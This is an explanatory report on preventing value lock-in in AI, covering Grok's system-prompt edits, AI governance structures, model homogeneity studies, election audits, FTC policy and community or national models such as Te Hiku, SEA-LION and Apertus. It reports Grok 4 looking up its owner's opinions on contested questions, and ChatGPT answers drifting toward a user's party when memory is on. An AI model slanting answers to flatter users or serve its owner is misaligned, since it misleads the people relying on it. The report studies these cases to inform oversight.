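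Freedman suggests keeping only jurors recruited in the last ω periods, so that earlier recruits can't outvote more recent ones. If the population's values move by at most δ in each period, the delay since jurors were recruited adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the average distance between their values and the population's current values. With yearly recruitment and a nine-year window, that is at most 4δ, or four years of change at the maximum rate. A shorter window reduces this lag but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well.

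The fixed features are harder to correct. If people came to care about something that none of the original features captured, such as the suffering of wild animals, new jurors could not give it weight. The operator would have to learn the features again, a resource-intensive step that the method is designed to avoid.

### The reversibility test

A safeguard against lock-in has to hold up against someone who wants to remove it. How well pluralism does this depends on who can remove it, how fast, and who would know. All three depend on where the pluralism comes from.

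| Source of the pluralism | Who can remove it | How fast | Who would know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions to the model | Any employee who can edit them | Minutes | Users, if the effect is obvious |
| Training | The developer | Usually weeks | Outsiders who tested the model before and after |
| A jury and voting rule | The system's operator | Minutes | Outsiders, if the operator publishes the votes |
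| A law | A legislature or court | Usually months or years | The public |

The best-documented removals concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions they add to every conversation. Such edits take effect quickly and don't require a full model update, as the programmer Lucas Hansen explained to Fortune (2025).

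On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI took more than a day to answer reporters' questions. According to The Decoder (2025), the company said the change was unauthorized, as it had said of an incident in February, and has since published its system prompts.

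In this case, one person could act overnight, and the public found out only because Grok's replies were so strange. In July, xAI itself changed the instructions, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. Grok was soon praising Hitler, and xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction for a time.

The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11 the prompt updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions, and that some changes followed Musk's public complaints. On July 8, for example, Grok said there could be infinitely many genders, and three days later it said there were two. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left,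 so a prompt doesn't override everything a model learned in training. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

The reporters used old prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok and show what had changed, which is a good argument for publishing prompts. But a published prompt may not show everything important that shapes a model's answers. When Grok 4 came out that summer, it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions, although its prompt told it to consult sources representing all sides. The Decoder reports the programmer Simon Willison's explanation that the model probably "knew" who owned the company that made it. xAI later said the behaviour had stopped.

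### Who can overrule whom

A company's governance could stop a single executive from removing a model's pluralism. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trust could therefore elect directors who would replace a chief executive for trying to make Claude serve one ideology. But shareholders may be able to overrule the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's users and the wider public have no vote on any of this.

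Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and most of them also sit on the company's board, so the two boards are unlikely to disagree. A board's formal power can also have little effect in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

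These structures offer some protection against one person acting deliberately, but little against drift, because trustees, directors and staff may share an outlook and see nothing to correct.

### Whether several developers are enough

If people can choose among developers, no single company can easily lock in its values. But the choice helps less if all the models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. For the 25 models reported in most detail, the average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 from China and GPT-4o from the United States both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models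 may not produce real diversity, and that repeated exposure to similar answers could make people think more alike.

Jiang and colleagues compared those scores with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a better comparison, replies to the same request that express different ideas, and finds a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of it remains, because replies in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the replies with different ideas did. Nobody collected human replies to the same requests, so the study can't show that models are more alike than people are.

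Schaeffer and colleagues also found that just changing the prompt produced more varied replies. But about 80 percent of the metaphors for time they collected from 15 newer models still compared time to a river.

Zhang and colleagues' study is stronger evidence of a shared outlook because it compared models with people. A family that switched among all 21 models in the study might rarely get an answer that put tradition first.

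On party politics, by contrast, models can differ sharply. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a research group called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US elections and told them not to evade the question. When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat about 97 percent of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican about 92 percent of the time. The test used the companies' developer interfaces, and the ordinary chat apps refused to answer the same question. Grok also refused in most races when the researchers named the candidates and turned off web search. The figures therefore describe one unusual setup, and they don't show that either company intended the result.

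Having several developers can therefore protect people from one company's politics, as long as people compare models and don't just choose the one that agrees with them. It offers less protection against values that the whole industry shares.

### Spreading or concentrating AI capability

The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* for spreading AI capability as widely as possible, because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He argues that competition among companies that keep their models private already makes a monopoly less likely, and that models anyone can download add further protection. Wide access would also let people defend their own computer systems and use one developer's AI to check another's.

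Others would prefer a few models under tight control, mainly because a mistake by any one developer could hurt everyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that some future technology might let small groups devastate civilization, and that preventing this could require much stronger global governance. Nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a company can shut down one that runs on its own computers. Having more developers may also increase the pressure to cut corners. Naam accepts that the danger could outweigh the benefits, and says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

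The two sides worry about different kinds of failure. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance each year of releasing a model that leads to a catastrophe. The yearly risk is 1 percent with one developer, about 2 percent with two and about 18 percent with 20. Suppose instead that each developer has a 10 percent chance of trying to lock in its values, and that it can succeed only if no rival offers people an alternative. The chance of a successful lock-in is 10 percent with one developer but at most 1 percent with two.

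On these invented numbers, the second developer provides most of the protection against lock-in, while later ones mostly add to the risk of catastrophe. That favours a handful of well-regulated developers over one developer or many. But the calculation assumes that developers act independently. If they hire from the same universities, train on the same data and answer to the same government, even 20 of them may not offer a real alternative. A small group is also easier for a government to pressure. And if wide access helps defenders as much as Naam expects, more developers would add less risk than calculated here.

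### Outside checks

Pluralism is most effective against drift when a company wants to avoid it. The company can collect people's preferences among varied replies, keep minority views in its answers and update its jury. Countering drift across the whole industry also requires outsiders to compare models with people rather than with other models. Public datasets like Community Alignment let researchers do this without access to a company's own data.

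Guarding against deliberate lock-in requires checks that the developer can't switch off. Published rules and prompts help, especially if the developer also publishes every change and keeps old versions available for testing. Outsiders still have to test what the model does, as Grok 4 showed, and what real users see. In the days before the November 2026 US midterms, Princeton University researchers had 160 people ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of past conversations on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that with memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's party.

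The effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what its answers emphasized. No single user could have noticed this, and an audit that used fresh accounts would have missed it too. A developer that wanted to favour one side could hide a similar slant in what its model's answers emphasize.

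Governments can punish AI companies for secretly steering their systems' outputs, but they can also abuse that power. In July 2026, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy under which an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. The law firm Steptoe notes that the proposal targets deliberate design choices, not ordinary errors, and that a clear disclosure can change what consumers reasonably expect. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to fix its values in place secretly.

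However, Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers could also break the law under the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They are right about the danger, because an agency that decides which answers count as distorted could lock in the government's values instead of a company's. Brookings adds that nobody can remove political bias from these models entirely, so such an agency could always find some bias to punish. A law that required companies to publish their instructions and admit independent testers would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to decide which answers are correct.

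People who learn that an assistant is slanted need to be able to switch to another. Naam thinks switching can stay very easy, since a chatbot doesn't become more useful to one person because their friends use it too. But it may get harder as assistants accumulate years of notes about their users and connect to their email, bank and employer. Regulators could require companies to let users take those notes to a rival, as many countries already do with phone numbers. Even then, if a school or benefits office has chosen the assistant, pupils or claimants have to rely on that institution to switch.

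## Do community-run and national language models give people collective control?

Community-run and national language models can give people collective control over part of an AI system, but rarely over all of it. Whether that control is collective also depends largely on who decides within the group, because a ministry, a laboratory or a few leaders may have sole control of a model that belongs to a country or a tribe.

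Pluralistic alignment mostly tries to make one model represent many groups, while a single developer stays in charge. The alternative is many models, each governed by the group it serves. A group with its own model doesn't have to persuade a company to include its views. It can also have authority over how people define, judge and revise the system, which Mushkani calls procedural pluralism.

### The layers of control

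A group can control some layers of an AI system but not others. Suppose a region wants an assistant that teaches children the local language.

| Layer | What the region can do if it controls this layer |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Choose the texts and recordings the model learns from, and refuse to share them |
| Training | Decide what the model should be good at, and fix faults that need retraining |
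| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Keep a copy, modify it and run it anywhere |
| Rules of behaviour | Decide how the assistant handles contested subjects, such as the region's history |
| Computing hardware | Keep the assistant running without a cloud company's permission |
| Deployment | Decide which schools use it, and for what |
| Shutting down or leaving | Withdraw the assistant, or switch to another without losing pupils' records |

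Weak control over one layer of an AI system can undo a region's control over another. If the region writes the rules but reaches the model through a company's servers, the company can retire the model. If the region has the weights and a suitable computer, nobody abroad can switch the model off, but it will become outdated unless the region can also retrain it.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes). *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) describes a 2013 meeting where elders resolved to nurture the region's Māori language and to use new technology to help it survive. Te Hiku later built software that turns Māori speech into text.

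The broadcaster needed recordings to train the software. Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. The software transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy, and mixed Māori and English speech with 82 percent. It powers an online transcription service, and about 20 Māori radio stations use Te Hiku's platform for sharing recordings.

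Most of the known funding came from the state. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports a grant from New Zealand's business ministry for Papa Reo, a project to build tools for Māori and other languages. Te Hiku applied for the money in 2019 and Papa Reo is a seven-year project, so the grant should be close to running out.

Te Hiku Media protects its work with a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that anyone who wants access to the Papa Reo tools must sign a legally binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori language. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains that the tools aren't open to everyone because most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public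 goods, so free access would mainly help those who already have computers and engineers.

The licence binds only people who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognize collective privacy rights. An IEEE Spectrum article republished by Telkom University (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori, which they learned from material that companies took without permission from the Māori communities and academics who produced it. Te Hiku's speech tools don't answer questions, so they can't replace those chatbots. The five iwi therefore have considerable control over their own tools but almost none over the chatbots that many of their members may use.

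### SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. In 2023, Singapore announced S$70 million for a wider programme of language models that includes SEA-LION.

AI Singapore trained the first versions of SEA-LION from scratch, then switched to adapting other developers' models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This is much cheaper and gave better results. A version built on Qwen, released in November 2025, scored highest among open models of its size on AI Singapore's own test of the region's languages. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built their Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION.

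A more recent version of AI Singapore's model is built on Apertus, the Swiss national model. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that researchers sometimes "need to know exactly what data was used", which most developers don't disclose (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Because AI Singapore can change base models, it can switch suppliers.

SEA-LION, a language model built by Singapore's national AI programme, handles Southeast Asian languages better but doesn't give people in the region a say in how it works. Singapore has about 6 million of Southeast Asia's nearly 700 million people. A Thai teacher who dislikes how the model describes Thai history can retrain a copy, given enough skill and money, but has no vote over the programme.

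### Apertus and South Korea's competition

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They publish its weights, its training code and details of its data, so outsiders can inspect almost everything about it. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on July 24, 2026, with better reasoning and the ability to process images and audio.

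The wider Swiss AI Initiative began with more than 20 million francs and over 10 million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Oleg Lavrovsky, its community lead, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about this.

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are weak evidence of use, but Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, including sensitive ones. A local company, Artificialy, adapted the smaller of the two original models for this purpose, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

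Translation is one of Apertus's strengths, since about 40 percent of its training data is in languages other than English. Its largest version is well behind open models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Liip, a Zurich agency, has tested it for answering residents' questions but has not yet used it for clients.

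South Korea chose a more competitive approach. In August 2025, its science ministry selected five teams to build national models, as part of a plan worth about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million). The ministry wanted the models to reach 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models, and it planned to eliminate teams in stages. LG's team came top in the first round, in January 2026. The ministry eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The entries were only weeks old, so the results measured test performance, not public use.

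### Who decides in each project

| Layer | Te Hiku | SEA-LION | Apertus | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Te Hiku, as guardian for contributors | The base model's developer, then AI Singapore | The research team | The companies |
| Training | Te Hiku's staff | The base model's developer, then AI Singapore | The research team | The companies, within the ministry's rules on originality |
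| Weights | Te Hiku, which gives outsiders access online | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download them | The companies, which have published some |
| Rules of behaviour | Te Hiku's language specialists | The base model's developer, then AI Singapore | The research team, unless a user retrains it | The companies |
| Computing hardware | Te Hiku owns its machines | AI Singapore and its suppliers | The public supercomputing centre | The companies and the government |
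| Deployment | Te Hiku approves each outside user | Whoever downloads it | Whoever downloads it | The companies, and whoever downloads it |
| Shutting down or leaving | Te Hiku can close access | Nobody can recall copies, and users can switch | Nobody can recall copies, and users can switch | The ministry can drop a team but can't recall copies |

Te Hiku keeps control by restricting access, which suits a small group that fears others will exploit its language. Apertus lets everyone have a copy, so any canton or company can leave and run the model itself, but the Swiss public can't stop someone from using it in a way most Swiss people would oppose.

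### Modular Pluralism

Instead of running separately, small models can advise a larger one. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, proposed the system that later lost to plain prompting in Shetty and colleagues' health tests. When a user asks a question, several community models each write a comment. What the general model does next depends on the form of pluralism:

- For Overton pluralism, it summarizes all the comments in one reply.
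- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it works out how likely each answer would be after reading each comment. The system then averages these distributions: d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ. The weights w add up to 1 and might be the communities' shares of the population.

The system was attractive because developers could add a model for a missing community without retraining the general model. Adding one trained on African cultural texts brought the system's answers an average of 6.7 percent closer to those of survey respondents in Nigeria and Kenya.

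Whoever runs the general model still chooses the communities, the instructions and the weights. Suppose three coastal communities' models show 80, 50 and 20 percent support for a fishing ban. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, overall support is 59 percent. If the operator swaps the first and last weights, it falls to 41 percent, even though no community's views have changed.

The general model also has a lot of freedom when it summarizes the community models' comments. On average, the final replies reflected only 51.2 percent of those comments, and 33.8 percent of the sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. Feng and colleagues think stronger models may be adding perspectives the community models missed. That could be useful, but a community has no way to object when its comment is left out.

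The communities did not build these models either. The researchers made six copies of a small model from the French company Mistral and trained them on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media posts. A real community could train and own such a model and refuse to let an operator use it. That would give the community some power over the operator, which nobody had in the experiment.

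### The case for decentralising alignment

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue for giving communities ownership of language models. Few organizations can afford to train a powerful model, and those few decide which views from the training data it repeats and which it suppresses. People then come to see the repeated views as normal. Collecting opinions from under-represented groups doesn't change this, because the company still controls the finished model.

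They want alignment to have three characteristics. The first is context, which means developers say whom a model serves and for what purpose, instead of claiming to serve humanity in general. The second is pluralism, which leaves room for people to disagree. The third is participation that gives people real influence over the result.

Peter and Devlin favour community-run models for some uses and shared ones for others. For a chatbot that advises voters, they favour a shared system under public oversight, with parties, citizens and independent monitors involved. If each party ran its own, voters might hear only from the party they already supported. For characters in video games, they would let each community train its own portrayal, license it to studios and withdraw it if a storyline was insulting. Communities wouldn't need to agree with one another, and a subgroup could break away and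 make its own version.

For the games, they suggest low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an idea they take from the researcher Kush Varshney. Developers leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on that adjusts their output. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary training changes nearly 16.8 million numbers. A typical add-on uses two narrow grids of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers in total, 0.4 percent as many. The add-on takes little computation to train and little space to store, and the community can share it without handing over the data used to train it.

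But an add-on works only with the base model it was trained for. If a company retires that model, the community has to start again, unless it has its own copy of the model's weights. A studio that already has a copy of the add-on could also keep using it after the community withdraws permission, so the community would need a contract and a court to stop it. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that many communities lack the money, time or expertise to make one, and that an add-on may not overcome the base model's biases. They also warn that people could use respect for a community's values to excuse oppression within it.

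### A proposal to protect cultural diversity

Owning a model gives a group no control over the other models its members use. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes rules that would also cover those models. Memetic capture is a process in which AI takes over how communities create, choose, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. People notice when they lose a job, but they may not miss what they lose through memetic capture, because culture shapes what they want.

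The proposal has four tiers:

1. An index would track how far people still produce, select and take part in culture, and how diverse AI-made culture is.
2. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for Indigenous and minority communities, would set binding priorities.
3. Regulators would turn these into standards for AI products. Communities could forbid or limit the use of their cultural material.
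4. An international body would coordinate the rules, with votes weighted by cultural diversity instead of wealth.

New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release. The assemblies would rank at about L4 on the Democracy Levels, because their decisions would bind regulators and some reviews would start automatically. The third tier would also give groups like Te Hiku legal protection against companies that never signed a licence.

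One part of the index could hide the loss it is meant to detect. It divides the diversity of AI-made culture by the diversity of human-made culture, with a maximum score of 1. Sahoo measures diversity by entropy, which is higher when there are more traditions and they are more equally common. Suppose a country has four equally common storytelling traditions (2 bits of entropy) and AI systems use only two of them equally (1 bit). The score is 0.5. If people then abandon the other two traditions, human culture also falls to 1 bit and the score rises to 1. Sahoo recognizes that the assemblies would have to adjust the standard if AI reduced human diversity. But if they kept the original four traditions as the standard, they would also count changes people had freely chosen as losses.

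Sahoo admits that many states lack the capacity to run such a system, that organized interests could capture the assemblies, and that asking for a community's values may freeze an identity its members are still arguing about. A government could also use approval before release to block any chatbot that criticized it.

### State control and internal minorities

A national model can free a country from relying on foreign companies without giving its citizens any control. Chinese companies make some of the world's best open models, but Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that decides which political views chatbots must exclude.

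Switzerland is a much better case for collective control. The Swiss can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, so they could in principle impose rules on Apertus, a Swiss language model. But they have no routine way to change how it behaves. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, list a core team from ETH Zurich and EPFL, with advisers from the supercomputing centre and a law firm. The team wrote a charter of principles for contested subjects and surveyed some Swiss residents about it, but didn't give them authority over it. Publishing a model's details lets people see what the researchers decided, but lets them change those decisions only in their own version.

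Communities also have internal disagreements. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, chairs the assembly of one of the five iwi. This ties the broadcaster closely to the people it serves, but gives one person two important positions. Māori dialects also differ, and a tool that works well for one may work badly for another. When Te Hiku gained access to some archive recordings in 2024, the conditions published by RNZ (2024) included a review of how well Te Hiku's tools handled dialects.

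Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, would rather build separate models for separate iwi. Keegan and a student, Kingsley Eng, made a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from under eight hours of recordings by one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. The voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. He is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi. The iwi would need a way to settle a dispute if one wanted to license the voice and another didn't.

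Smaller groups agree more easily, but they have less data and money. A full language model needs far more of both than a synthetic voice does. IEEE Spectrum reports that even the voice depended partly on an unconditional grant from Google and a year of donated computing from a Wellington company.

### Dependence on foreign models and chips

All four projects rely on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Te Hiku trains its models on eight of them, and Apertus uses thousands. A group that owns its machines doesn't depend on a cloud company, but it is still vulnerable to a shortage of new chips. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Switzerland and Singapore. It withdrew the rule that May, before the caps took effect, but the episode showed that a friendly government could limit both countries'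 plans.

American companies can depend on foreign models too. Airbnb said in 2025 that its customer service assistant relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Once a company has built its software around a model, that model can be hard to replace, whether its developer is Chinese or American.

Relying on a downloaded model creates less dependence than relying on a company's servers. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen that runs in Singapore, although it could stop releasing new versions. A copy may also carry over its developer's political limits, which the people adapting it might not notice. South Korea's rule against foreign components avoids this, but it rules out adapting a foreign model, the cheap method that gave SEA-LION its best results.

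### What partial control is worth

A group that refuses all outside AI may put itself at a serious disadvantage. If Ticino used only Apertus, its programmers would have a weaker tool than their competitors, and the canton would face the same pressure to match rivals that firms do. But Ticino can use Apertus to translate sensitive documents, which the model does well, and buy other services elsewhere.

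A group with an alternative can also buy on better terms. Suppose a commercial translation service is worth 100 a year to a canton, and the canton's own model would be worth 60 after costs. The company can't charge more than 40, because above that the canton would do better with its own model. If the canton had no model, the company could charge almost 100. The canton can also insist that documents stay in Switzerland by threatening to use its own model instead, even if it never does.

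This bargaining power weakens if the canton's own model stops improving. If the commercial service becomes worth 200 and the canton's model is still worth 60, the company can charge up to 140 and keep the whole gain. The canton also needs staff who can run its model, or the company won't believe that the canton could switch to it.

A small group can gain influence without a rival product. Digital.govt.nz, a New Zealand government website, describes a public innovation lab that uses Te Hiku's licence by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. Five iwi in the far north changed how a government body handles Māori knowledge, but they can't make OpenAI do the same.
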